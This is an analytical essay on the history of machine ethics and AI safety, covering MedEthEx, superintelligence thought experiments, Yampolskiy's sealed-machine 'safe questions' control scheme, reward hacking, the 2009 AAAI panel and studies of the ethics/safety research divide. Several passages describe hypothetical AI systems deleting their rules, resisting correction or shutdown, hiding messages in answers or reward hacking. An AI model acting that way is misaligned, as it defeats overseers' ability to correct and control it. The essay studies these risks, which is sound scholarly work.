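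But MedEthEx had learned nothing about violations that serious, because nobody in its training cases forced a treatment on a patient. Anderson and colleagues therefore left out the rating of −2 for autonomy. A person also had to supply the ratings. Anderson and colleagues recommended starting with programs that only give advice, partly because people would still make the ethical decisions. MedEthEx stayed under control because people could ignore its advice, but they could have ignored any other program that only gave advice just as easily, whatever its ethics.

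### The Golem Genie

Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm of the Singularity Institute extended this kind of argument to moral theories in general. They summarized it in *The Singularity and Machine Ethics* (2011) and published the full version as *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012).

They ask the reader to imagine an unstoppable genie that will return in fifty years and demand a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe forever. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what people tell it. The genie is so powerful that it will achieve its goals by methods nobody expects, and so literal that it will not use common sense to fill gaps in its instructions.

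Muehlhauser and Helm then replace the genie with a "machine superoptimizer", a term they prefer to "superintelligence" because people associate intelligence with good qualities such as honesty. If programmers told such a machine to maximise pleasure, it might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds that repeat one blissful experience. If they told it to minimise human suffering, it could painlessly kill everyone. A machine told to satisfy as many human desires as possible might rewire people's brains so that they wanted only to lie on the ground, because this would be easier than satisfying billions of conflicting wishes.

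They think adding rules does not help much. If the rules are separate from the machine's goals, the machine will treat them as obstacles and might delete them or build another machine without them. Programmers could instead write the rules into the goals, but then they would have to define words such as "harm" and "human", and any mistake in a definition would bring the original problem back.

Muehlhauser and Helm doubted that people could avoid these problems by stating their values more carefully. They cited an experiment in which researchers showed men photographs of two women and asked which face was more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give a man the photograph he had rejected. Very few noticed, and those who did not readily explained the choice they had not made. One said he liked the woman's smile, although he had chosen a solemn face. People who can be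 this wrong about why they prefer a face probably cannot write down everything they value.

Muehlhauser and Helm themselves suggested value extrapolation. Programmers would give the machine the values that people would have if they knew more and had the desires they wished they had. If someone wants cake but wishes they didn't, for example, the machine would go by the wish. Yudkowsky had proposed a version of this for all of humanity. Muehlhauser and Helm admitted that nobody knew whose values to extrapolate, whether different people's values would converge, or whether a machine would keep those values while it improved itself. When they asked for comments on the forum Less Wrong, in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, 'The Singularity and Machine Ethics'*, one reader complained that the chapter spent a long time on the problem, said very little about solutions and then just ended.

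Their argument works well against a goal that a programmer fully specifies in advance, as in the example of Ana and Ben. It shows less about machine ethics as a whole, because they had no space to test several theories they listed, including virtue theories and the duties that the Andersons adopted after JEREMY. Their argument therefore refutes JEREMY, the Andersons' first program, but not the program that replaced it.

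The assumption that machines take instructions literally is also out of date. Today's language models understand ordinary requests much as a person would, but a system can understand what people want and still do whatever its training rewarded. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) compares reinforcement learners, which learn by maximising a numerical reward, to hedonistic act utilitarians. It argues that many classic objections to utilitarianism reappear in AI as reward hacking, in which a program earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Muehlhauser and Helm had excluded reinforcement learners from their argument, partly because they thought such machines might never become superintelligent. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train leading models, so their argument probably applies to a kind of system they did not have in mind.

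### Assumptions that hold for weak machines

*Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009), a short paper for a computing and philosophy conference in Tokyo, explains better why a method could work in a household robot and fail later. Shulman and his colleagues, then visiting fellows at the Singularity Institute, argued that machine ethicists relied partly on assumptions about the robot's situation. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, doesn't need a principle about letting people stop it, since its owner can pick it up. The paper lists four such assumptions and what designers would have to achieve without them.

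| Assumption about ordinary machines | What a superintelligent machine would need instead |
|---|---|
| People design the machine, and it cannot alter its own design | Goals that it does not wish to rewrite |
| People are more powerful, so they can make cooperation worth the machine's while | A preference for the same outcomes as humanity, for their own sake |
| People can test it in conditions much like those in which it will work | Motives that stay safe as its knowledge, abilities and incentives change |
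| People develop it in small steps and can supervise each one | Goals that are already right if its intelligence suddenly jumps |

All four assumptions on this list were true of MedEthEx, which supports the machine ethicists' position on the machines they were building. The list is more useful than the genie because it also shows what would have to change before their methods became unsafe.

Shulman and colleagues were less convincing about what to build. They distinguished machines that follow rules for particular situations from machines that choose whichever action best serves an explicit goal. Only the second kind copes well with situations nobody foresaw, so Shulman and colleagues wanted a superintelligence to be closer to that design. But the machine that drugs Ana and Ben is also of the second kind, and its flexibility lets it find the drug. Shulman and colleagues recognised that the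 outcome would depend entirely on giving the superintelligence values that fully reflected humanity's, and that people have little insight into the causes of their own moral intuitions.

They also blurred Moor's categories by describing machine ethicists as divided over whether to go beyond implicit ethical agents to full ones, which leaves out the explicit agents that Moor and the Andersons wanted. Even so, their conclusion was friendly to the field. They treated superintelligence as a proper subject for machine ethics and wrote that machine ethicists should begin to study these problems in greater depth.

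### Safety engineering in place of ethics

Yampolskiy, who had already criticised machine ethics with Fox, thought trying to improve machines' ethical decisions was a mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, Yampolskiy (2013) argued that people need machines that are "inherently safe and law abiding", not machines that debate right and wrong. He pointed out that a machine whose moral behaviour matched a human's would sometimes behave immorally, as people do. In an interview with Muehlhauser, he used the example of a military drone. Engineers can treat the drone as a product that has to meet a specification if it only finds possible targets and a person decides whether to fire. But a drone that decides whom to kill is making an ethical judgement, and Yampolskiy thought nobody should give it that power.

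He also described a method of control unlike anything in the Andersons' programs. People would keep a superintelligent machine sealed off and ask it only "safe questions", meaning questions they could have answered without it. Suppose a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to test, and asks the machine which to try first because there is no reason to prefer either. A good answer could save three years, and a bad one would leave the scientist no worse off than an unlucky guess. The answer is also a single bit of information, so the machine has very little room to hide a message in it. The method is ingenious, but people would be tempted to ask more useful questions, and a competitor who asked them would gain an advantage.

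Yampolskiy challenged researchers to build systems that could prove they were still safe after improving themselves, but he doubted anyone would succeed. He conceded to Muehlhauser that safety engineering works only for machines that are not fully autonomous. He thought fully autonomous machines could never be safe and should not be built, though he expected someone would build them. Muehlhauser regarded the two approaches as complementary, with engineered constraints for limited machines and shared goals for autonomous ones. Yampolskiy's criticism of machine ethics therefore does not show that safety engineers had a solution the ethicists had missed. He also directed much of that criticism at full ethical agents, which Moor had considered too ambitious a goal.

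*Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes machines that behave in an ethically acceptable way from machines that can reason about ethics. According to the paper, machine ethicists pursue ethical reasoning as a means to acceptable behaviour. Yampolskiy thought it was the wrong means. But neither good reasoning nor a record of good behaviour gives people a way to stop a machine. Even if their robot had always behaved well, Ana and Ben would want a working off switch, because they could not be certain that it always would.

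In July 2014, Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, published a more general criticism, *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*. Brundage (2014) argued that machine ethics might make ethical behaviour more likely in some situations but could not guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world. Ana and Ben's robot would face all three obstacles. People disagree about whether 40 years of drugged bliss would be good, no machine can calculate every consequence of an action, and many of the robot's estimates would be wrong. The same obstacles would affect value extrapolation, so Brundage's criticism is not a reason to prefer the newcomers' approach.

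Brundage also argued that machine ethics would not be enough to ensure good social outcomes even if researchers solved its technical problems. Gradual dependence is an example, because if machine ethics succeeded, people would have more reason to trust machines with decisions and might come to depend on them sooner.

### Machines that learn and revise

Machine ethicists could reply that few of them wanted a powerful machine to follow one fixed formula. Many thought machines should learn. The philosopher Marcello Guarini, for example, trained a small neural network to classify cases of killing and letting die, and it gave plausible answers to cases it had not seen. He concluded that a machine would also need principles, so that it could question and revise what it had first learned. In his view, designers who build a machine that cannot do this assume that they have made no moral or engineering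 mistakes.

A machine with this ability might notice that drugging Ana and Ben was a mistake. Guarini wanted machines to have it, but Shulman and colleagues wanted nearly the opposite, a machine with no motivation to rewrite its goals. A machine that can revise its values may correct its designers' errors or abandon values that they got right. Neither side had a way to ensure that it would only correct errors.

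Muehlhauser and Helm also objected that a machine may learn the wrong lesson from its examples. They quoted a story about an army that trained a neural network to recognise tanks hidden in a forest. The network did well until the researchers gave it new photographs. The researchers then realised they had photographed the forest with tanks on a sunny day and without tanks on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

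The hybrid approach that Wallach and Allen recommended is meant to deal with such failures. Vishwanath and Slavkovik summarised the case for it in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* in June 2025. Rules cannot cover every situation, and designers cannot control what a machine learns from its environment, so a hybrid uses rules and learning to make up for each other's weaknesses. A household robot could learn what people enjoy and have a firm rule against drugging them. It would then do serious harm only where its learning and its rules both failed. This is sensible engineering for an ordinary robot, which would rarely come across such a case, but a machine that searches through millions of actions for the highest score is much more likely to find one.

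Another reply comes from virtue ethics. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) proposes that machines learn by imitating people of good character, and argues that a system with the virtues of temperance and friendship towards humans would not pose a control problem. Temperance suits this purpose because a temperate machine would not pursue the largest possible total of anything. But the claim about control is nearly true by definition, because a machine that really was a temperate friend would presumably let people switch it off. People would still have to work out whether a machine's friendship was real or a good imitation.

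### Yudkowsky and Allen in the same book

The two groups argued directly in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a collection Moor co-edited that also contains Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter. Yudkowsky (2012) warned in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. Allen's commentary follows Yudkowsky's chapter.

As Allen explains, Yudkowsky described two ways to fail. In a philosophical failure, designers choose the wrong target, as with the machine that drugs Ana and Ben. In a technical failure, they wrongly assume that a system will work outside the conditions in which they tested it, as with the network that learned the weather. Allen thought these warnings were hard to fault but gave no practical advice, and compared them to a stockbroker's "buy low, sell high".

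He also complained that Yudkowsky cited nothing more recent than 2004, although many books and articles since then had proposed specific designs for well-behaved autonomous systems. The complaint is accurate. The chapter lists fifteen works, including the film *The Matrix*, and none comes from the machine ethics of 2005 onwards. This is probably because Yudkowsky was reusing older material, since much of the text seems to come from a chapter he had published in 2008. But Allen wanted to know whether Yudkowsky thought any of the recent work was on the right track and, if not, why not, and the reuse of older material does not answer that.

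Even the tank story was doubtful. Allen remembered hearing it more than 25 years earlier, and Yudkowsky admitted in a note that he had not found a first-hand report and that the story might be apocryphal. He added that failures of this type are a real concern for people who build neural networks. Muehlhauser and Helm told the same story without that warning.

Allen's most useful point was that the risks depend on how engineers develop superhuman AI. A machine that reasons from explicit principles will probably fail in different ways from one that learns implicitly, and developing it through self-driving cars may carry different risks from developing it through military robots. Allen objected that Yudkowsky skipped these differences by asking readers to "flash forward" to when AI is already superhuman.

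Allen was largely right about this. Today's leading systems learn from enormous amounts of text and from people's ratings of their answers, and making them safer requires knowing how that training works. But some dangers do not depend much on how a machine was developed. Any machine that maximises a total without limits may find an extreme way to increase it, whether its designers started from a car or a missile. Allen also did not name a design from machine ethics that would keep a superhuman machine under control.

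### Who used whose work

A few writers contributed to both literatures. J. Storrs Hall, of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing in Palo Alto, gave a lecture in December 2006 that clearly describes the problem of changing values. *Ethics for Machines* uses a simple model of a mind with two parts, a world model that predicts the result of each action and a utility function that rates how good the result is. A learning machine can improve its world model by checking its predictions against what happens. It has no similar way to improve its utility function, because it can evaluate a new one only by using the old one.

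Hall wanted machines to be able to grow morally, as children do when they grow out of their early morality of "mine, mine, mine", so he did not conclude that designers should freeze the utility function. He proposed looking for properties of a mind that stay the same each time the machine redesigns itself. If anyone could find such a property, it would reconcile Guarini's wish for revision with Shulman and colleagues' wish for stability. The Andersons included a later chapter by Hall on self-improving machines in their 2011 volume, so a standard collection on machine ethics covered this problem four years before the San Juan conference.

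Steve Torrance, who had taken part in the 2005 symposium, wrote in 2012 that the literature on the singularity had perhaps been useful in showing how intelligent and independent AI agents might become. Citing Yudkowsky, he thought this made it more urgent for machine ethicists to ensure that AI was friendly.

Hibbard, whose paper the symposium had rejected, replied to a draft of Yudkowsky's chapter that the tank story does not apply to reinforcement learning in general. According to Yudkowsky's notes, Hibbard had by then replaced his original proposal with a two-layer system. The machine would learn to recognise happiness from people's expressions of agreement, and the happiness it recognised would serve as the reward for its actions. This deals with the smiling dolls, since people would not agree that a doll was happy, but not with the drug, because Ana and Ben would agree that they were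 happy after taking it.

The newcomers used the machine ethicists' work more than the machine ethicists used theirs. Six of the nineteen works that Shulman and colleagues cite are about machine ethics or roboethics. Muehlhauser and Helm cite the Andersons, Wallach and Allen, Guarini, Moor and several others, but mostly for approaches that Muehlhauser and Helm expected to fail with a superintelligence. They adopted one positive conclusion, that a machine's goals must be explicit to be safe, citing a paper by Bringsjord's group from the 2005 symposium. The newcomers could not do much with a program that handled 18 medical cases. Machine ethicists mostly took problems or a sense of urgency from the newcomers. They could hardly have taken much more, because work on Friendly AI had produced good descriptions of problems but no program that anyone could test.

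### Moral reasoning and control in present systems

Wallach and the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2020) criticise the value alignment approach to superintelligent AI in *Moral machines*, a chapter that reuses the title of Wallach's book with Allen. They argue that the approach's usual concepts, such as utility functions, goals and preferences, suit computers but have no ethical significance in themselves. In their view, people can be sure that human-level or superintelligent systems are safe only if those systems embody something like virtue or moral character.

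By then Wallach was treating superintelligence as a problem for machine ethics, which he and Allen had mostly declined to do in 2008. The criticism fits the household example, because the rule treats Ana and Ben only as places where pleasure can occur. However, a machine's character is at least as hard to specify and check as its utility function.

Researchers have since made progress on moral reasoning. *MoralReason* (2025) added utilitarian, duty-based and virtue-based reasoning to each of 680 ambiguous moral scenarios. It reports that language models trained on this material could apply a chosen framework to new situations. This is close to what the Andersons wanted, on a much larger scale.

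Other results are less encouraging. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tested 14 language models on 27 moral dilemmas. Versions that reasoned before answering were more decisive and justified their answers more coherently, but the reasoning could also take them further from human norms. In some dilemmas about self-sacrifice or harm to family members, the models disagreed sharply with most people. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models' moral judgements are closer to those of humans, but that the distance shrinks slowly, following a power law with an exponent of 0.10. Halving it would take a model about a thousand times larger. Extended reasoning also helped, especially in smaller models.

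All three studies measure how well models judge moral questions, not whether people can correct or stop the models. A model could give a good answer about Ana and Ben in a test and still resist correction when acting on its own. Vishwanath and Slavkovik claim that neither machine ethicists nor alignment researchers have come closer to getting AI agents to behave ethically. That seems too harsh on the alignment researchers, whose use of human feedback Vishwanath and Slavkovik themselves call effective. But the two are right that current systems fall well short of a machine that can reflect on its past decisions and improve on them.

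Writers still disagree about whether control is a separate problem. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI systems have no intrinsic reason to dominate or exterminate people, and that the remaining danger is a system unintentionally harming others while pursuing its users' goals. It adds, as reassurance, that models seem to get better at moral reasoning as their reasoning improves. This argument repeats the Andersons' reply about selfishness and has the same weakness, because a system may resist people simply to finish a task they gave it. The argument also assumes that people can monitor and retrain models, which a system that resisted could prevent.

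*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that developers who try to control sophisticated AI rely on the threat of modifying it or shutting it down. The threat works only if the AI values its own survival and its designers can permanently keep an advantage over it in information and physical power. Shulman and colleagues had questioned in 2009 the assumption that designers could keep their advantage in power. *Against Coercion* proposes replacing coercion with a social contract between people and AI. But an AI that had become more powerful than people could break the contract, so people would still depend on it wanting to keep its word.

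## Whether a field that dismisses a question is responsible for it

Computer ethicists and machine ethicists had university posts and journals, and many of the people who raised the alarm about AI did not. Outsiders who disagree with academics are usually wrong, so they need a reason to trust their own judgement. The best reason available to the newcomers is a short argument:

1. People should normally defer to the relevant experts.
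2. On AI catastrophe there were no relevant experts.
3. So people were entitled to judge the question for themselves.

The second premise is that no field was responsible for the question. This matters because if a field was responsible, the newcomers needed a better reason for disagreeing. The first premise is also open to dispute, and in 2017 two writers who both cared about catastrophic risks took opposite sides on it.

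### How far to defer

Yudkowsky attacked the first premise in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. Peter McCluskey's *Book review* describes Yudkowsky's target as a reluctance to believe that one knows better than the average person. Yudkowsky looked for a middle way between excessive respect for prestigious institutions and most outsiders' cynicism about them.

He started from the stock market, which is hard to beat because anyone who spots a mispriced share can profit by trading on it, and the trading corrects the price. Most institutions have no such mechanism. A researcher who notices that a question is missing from the journals may gain nothing by saying so, which fits Bostrom's explanation of why universities neglected extinction. Anyone who suspects that the experts have missed something should therefore examine the incentives in that case. One reader, commenting under the chapter *Against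 Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, summarized the point as being that general maxims about how much to trust experts are counterproductive, and thought this fairly obvious.

Yudkowsky defers to some people. He expects a physicist to know more than he does about photons, and he keeps reconsidering oracle AI, which he doubts is useful, because Bostrom thinks it may be important. But he rejects a rule that makes people ignore what they know about their own reasoning. Suppose a third of the people who believe they are awake are dreaming. Someone who considered only that statistic would have to conclude that he had a one-in-three chance of being asleep, even while sitting at his desk reading. He is entitled to use his other evidence, although a dreamer might claim to have it too. Similarly, Yudkowsky thinks a person who has studied common errors of reasoning may take that into account, although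 a crank could say the same.

The example shows that some details about oneself must count. But unlike the evidence that one is awake, the evidence that one reasons better than a profession is rarely overwhelming.

Gregory Lewis, who was then researching catastrophic biological risks, defended a very strong version of the first premise in "In Defence of Epistemic Modesty". In his example, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is only 40% sure. They are equally good at identifying trees and have heard each other's reasons. An onlooker who knew only this should settle on 60%. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should too, because neither has any reason to think the mistake is the other's. Adam can't justify staying at 80% by citing the leaves, because he already used them to reach that figure and would be counting them twice. If Beatrice were a botanist, Adam should move nearly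 all the way to her figure, because her judgment would be much more reliable than his.

Lewis reasonably asks people who explain away expert opinion why their own judgment would be better. Ethicists may have had no incentive to study superintelligence, but that does not mean Yudkowsky's institute would judge it well, and the institute had its own incentives.

Results from forecasting tournaments partly support both writers. A few people outperform the average year after year, as Yudkowsky would expect, but a careful average of many forecasts beats almost every individual.

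Lewis's position is still compatible with the argument from missing experts. He admits that some subjects, including his own, have hardly any experts, and recommends consulting specialists in neighbouring fields. He also distinguishes between believing an idea and investigating it. A researcher can pursue an unpopular idea while admitting that the majority is probably right, and without such researchers nobody would discover the majority's mistakes. So even a thoroughly modest person could have worked on AI takeover in 2005, because modesty would have limited only how confident they were.

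The relevant experts are not always easy to identify, either. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether a vastly more powerful explosive was on its way. Specialists in explosives would probably have said no, but the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Choosing between them requires knowing something about the question and about what each group has studied. Lewis concedes that this begins to look like the case-by-case judgement he distrusts. So both writers would have to find out what the supposed experts on AI had done.

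### What a dismissal is worth

When an outsider's worry has no academic support, relevant experts may never have considered it, may have dismissed it in passing, or may have studied it and concluded that it is mistaken. The last two can sound identical in a newspaper, but they should affect the outsider's beliefs very differently.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will escape human control this century unless people work to prevent it. How much an expert's dismissal should change that estimate depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the chance that the expert would dismiss the worry if it were mistaken, divided by the chance that the expert would dismiss it if it were correct.

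| What the experts did | Chance of dismissal if the worry is mistaken | Chance of dismissal if it is correct | Likelihood ratio | Outsider's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never considered it | – | – | – | 20% |
| Dismissed it in passing | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 19% |
| Studied it and rejected it | 80% | 10% | 8 | 3% |

The last column is easiest to check with 1,000 hypothetical worries like this one, 200 correct and 800 mistaken. Experts who dismiss worries in passing would reject 180 of the correct ones and 760 of the mistaken ones, so 180 of the 940 rejected worries, or 19%, would be correct. Experts who studied each worry would reject 20 of the correct ones and 640 of the mistaken ones, so 20 of the 660 rejected worries, or 3%, would be correct.

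Experts who dismiss worries carelessly are right most of the time, because most of the worries they dismiss are mistaken. But their dismissal is almost no evidence that a given worry is mistaken, because they would have dismissed almost anything that sounded like science fiction.

The same reasoning applies to the newcomers. An institute that exists to reduce the risk from AI will probably say that the risk is serious whether or not it is. If it would say so 95% of the time when the risk is serious and 90% of the time when it isn't, its warning should raise the outsider's estimate only from 20% to 21%. The outsider would then have to examine the institute's arguments.

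There is no clear case of machine ethicists studying AI takeover and then rejecting it. Allen, Wallach and Smit dismissed the idea in passing on the first page of their 2006 article. Wallach and Allen's later reasons for starting with modest machines would have held about equally well whether or not superintelligence was dangerous, so they are not much evidence either way. Bringsjord's rebuttal of Joy came closest to a considered rejection, but it was one person's lecture.

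### Five tests of responsibility

Cardiologists don't just have opinions about heart disease; they take responsibility for it as a field. They claim it as their subject, train new doctors in it, fund research and review each other's results, reply to people who doubt their advice, and change that advice when trials contradict it. Each of these five activities is a test of whether a community is responsible for a question, and together they are what the fourth grade, *take responsibility*, requires in practice. They also make a community's opinion more informative, because people who must answer critics and correct mistakes are less likely to dismiss a correct worry.

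| Does the field... | Computer ethics before 2015 | Machine ethics before 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| claim the question? | Partly. Moor wanted policies on when to trust computers, but he did not mention takeover | Briefly. The Andersons offered an answer to Joy, and Wallach once counted Friendly AI as part of the field |
| train people in it? | Partly. Students could read Wiener, Weizenbaum and Moor on control and delegation | Barely. A standard collection had a chapter on self-improving machines |
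| fund and review work on it? | On accidental nuclear war, yes, though mostly through computer scientists | Rarely. Bringsjord's group hoped to prevent a takeover, and a reviewer rejected Hibbard's paper |
| answer outsiders? | Hardly, on takeover | Yes. Bringsjord answered Joy, and Allen and Wallach answered supporters of Friendly AI |
| revise its view? | It had no settled view of takeover to revise | Partly. Wallach came to want more human oversight but remained sceptical about superintelligence |

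Computer ethics covered accidents fairly well, dependence less well and takeover badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the field's subject as the social and ethical effects of information technology, which is broad enough to include human extinction. But a definition this broad also includes everything from spam to nuclear war, so the field cannot be blamed for neglecting any one topic.

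Computer ethicists' publications are better evidence of which questions they took on. In the titles and abstracts of about a thousand articles from 2003 to 2009, the most prominent terms were "privacy", "ethics" and "Internet". Terms about artificial moral agents formed a small group some way from the rest. A term had to occur at least six times to be counted, so the analysis could easily have missed a few articles about loss of control. But if the field had treated the question as one of its main responsibilities, it would probably have published enough about it for the analysis to detect.

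Machine ethics did better at answering critics than at anything else. It was also a tiny field. In a 2008 abstract reproduced on PhilArchive, Wallach described its activity as articles, conference workshops and "a few experiments". A field that small could reasonably decline a question as large as superintelligence, but its long-term ambitions made declining harder to justify. According to PhilPapers' summary of *Machine ethics*, the field's ultimate aim is to understand morality and natural science well enough to engineer a fully autonomous, moral machine. People who hope to build such a machine have some duty to consider what happens if it turns out autonomous but not moral.

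Dismissing a question can also create a duty that silence would not. If an engineer's neighbours ask about a dam and she says she has not inspected it, nobody will blame her if it bursts. If she tells them it is safe, they may stop looking for someone to inspect it, and she is partly responsible for what follows. Allen, Wallach and Smit were closer to the engineer who called the dam safe, at least on their first page, while ethicists who wrote nothing about takeover were like the one who said she had not inspected it.

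A field can therefore decline a question without doing anything wrong, but its members then can't expect outsiders to treat their opinions on that question as expert.

### The AI researchers' own inquiry

AI researchers had at least as strong a claim to relevant expertise as either group of ethicists. They knew how the machines worked and what limited them. They had also examined the question as a profession, through the AAAI panel of 2008–09.

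Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research commissioned the panel while president of the association, and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the chairs. They include Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Moor, the Andersons, Wallach and Allen are not on the list, and neither are Bostrom or Yudkowsky. The panel's charge, published by AAAI, was to address the "myths and potential realities" of anxieties about the long-term future, and to consider whether guidelines or policies should constrain autonomous systems.

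The members divided into three groups. One dealt with the pace of AI and people's fears of losing control, another with shorter-term problems, and the third with ethics and law. They talked by email and phone for several months and met at Asilomar in California at the end of February 2009. The chairs chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. Some members presented highlights in a one-hour session at a large AI conference that July, according to the programme of IJCAI (2009).

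In August, the chairs published their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). It describes how the first group reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and on principles for controlling autonomous systems. The group's members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control. They suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable. They also wanted people to focus more on shorter-term problems.

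However, the panel thought more research would be valuable on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. Some members wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to work out how likely its different versions were. It is odd that the panel also proposed to reassure the public about an event that some of its members thought nobody had adequately defined.

The interim report does not explain why the scientists were comfortable. It does not argue that an intelligence explosion is impossible or that people could stop one, and it does not estimate the probability. The closest it comes to a reason is the chairs' remark that AI scientists found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. The chairs also presented the fear of losing control mainly as one that lay people had picked up from novels, films and futurists. The report does not mention Wiener or Good,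 two distinguished scientists who had raised the problem more than forty years earlier.

The other two groups considered more practical matters. The second recommended research on privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning, and on smooth transitions between automated reasoning and human control. It also warned that criminals or hostile governments might use AI to study people and organisations over a long period and then attack them in secret. The third considered who would be liable when a machine made a serious mistake, and how people would respond to machines that appeared to have feelings. Horvitz and Selman mention the value of engaging ethicists when discussing these two subjects. The panel thus treated loss of control as a matter for AI researchers and left liability and machines' apparent feelings to ethicists and lawyers, much as the agenda attached to the open letter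 did in 2015.

The panel's scepticism was stronger evidence than a passing dismissal, because able people had read some of the literature and discussed it for months, but it was weaker evidence than a real investigation. If such a panel would have been sceptical 90% of the time when the worry was mistaken and 60% of the time when it was correct, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and the outsider in the earlier example should lower their estimate from 20% to about 14%. The agreement of the panel's 25 members counts for little more than one opinion, because they had similar training and reached their view together. Twenty-five *independent* dismissals, each as weak as the one in the table, would lower the estimate to about 6%.

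Later events suggest that the panel's view depended more on the state of the technology than on any flaw in the argument for concern. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, which share their title with a session at San Juan, Selman recalled that the general sentiment in 2009 was that there was "no high urgency for immediate action". The warnings had come from outside AI and seemed alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. But the argument for expecting trouble from a superintelligence had never depended on how well machines could perceive in 2009.

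That change of mind counts in the researchers' favour on the fifth test, and they do reasonably well on some of the others. Their association had commissioned the inquiry, which answered the public's fears, though not the best arguments for them. The inquiry also had a much longer successor, which Horvitz (2014) traces back to the panel in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers do worst on training, because the panel did not propose that students of AI learn about loss of control.

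The ethicists knew about the inquiry. Wallach and Allen (2009) listed the panel's members in a July blog post, *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The chairs' report was still in its interim version three years later, when Moor's collection *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted it as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman 2012). The collection therefore included both the panel's scepticism and Yudkowsky's warnings.

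From August 2009, then, the second premise of the argument from missing experts, that there was nobody to defer to, was no longer true as stated. Relevant experts had considered the question briefly, and most of them were sceptical. The newcomers could reply that so brief an inquiry, with no published reasons, should not have changed anyone's view much. That reply seems right, but it requires an assessment of what the panel did, which the original premise did not.

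### Whether the fields later merged

After 2015, people who worried about AI argued increasingly about priorities. Researchers in what is now called AI ethics concentrate on fairness, accountability and harms that AI already causes, while those in AI safety work on controlling more capable systems. Critics of AI safety say that talk of extinction takes money and attention away from people AI is harming now. Allen had made a similar point in 2011 with his story about human cloning and the octuplets. Critics of AI ethics complain that its calls for justice are often too vague for engineers to carry out.

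*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), one of two recent studies to measure how far apart AI ethics and AI safety researchers are, used a language model to score 3,555 papers, about half from each field. Each paper was scored on how seriously it dealt with the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Nearly all the papers (95.4%) scored low on both. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers did not refer to the other field at all. Papers that rejected the other field's approach outright were rare, but more than four times as common in ethics (1.48%) as in safety (0.34%).

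These figures depend on the model's judgement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves and at first agreed with the model only moderately. Their agreement became substantial after they read its explanations and revised some of their own scores, so the final agreement figure is not an independent check. A low score does not always indicate neglect, since a paper on making image recognition less sensitive to noise may have no reason to discuss discrimination or human extinction.

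Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked at who writes papers with whom. They used keywords to label 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 as safety, ethics or mixed. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. With two groups of similar size, about half of collaborations would do so by chance.

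The separation is probably smaller than that figure suggests. The corresponding percentages for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%) combine to exactly 83.1% if one excludes every collaboration involving an author with a mixed record, and those authors were 51% of the people in the network. Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields. Most of that concentration, which makes the link look fragile, comes from the shape of the network and has little to do with safety or ethics, since the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random.

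The studies show that the two fields had not merged by 2025, even though many individuals had worked on both. They provide little evidence about the years before 2015. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's ethics papers begin in 2018, when the two conferences they come from were founded, and Roytburg and Miller's papers begin in 2020. The ethicists in both studies mostly work on fairness and accountability, so they are at best partial successors to Moor or the Andersons. A division in 2020 could also have begun after 2015, when funding for AI safety and public concern about biased algorithms both grew quickly. Co-authorship is also a poor guide to intellectual influence. Weizenbaum, for example, built on Wiener's article without writing anything with him.

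The Swedish technical university KTH publishes a classification that sorts research papers into small groups. It is a less direct source but comes closer to the right period. One group of 283 papers has "machine ethics" as its leading label. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey of responses to catastrophic risk is ranked as the most central paper in that group, and Yampolskiy and Fox's article on safety engineering is third. On this evidence, research on AI catastrophe was central to machine ethics by 2015.

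But the ranking gives a paper credit for citing others in its group, and 28 of the survey's references were to papers in this one. The ranking therefore confirms that the newcomers read the machine ethicists, but not that the machine ethicists read the newcomers. The grouping also differs between versions of the classification. In another version, also from KTH, machine ethics shares a group with the philosophy of information, and "AI safety" is a label on a separate group, alongside the protection of critical infrastructure. A better test would be to count how many machine ethics papers published between 2005 and 2014 cite Good, Bostrom or Yudkowsky, and to check why they do.
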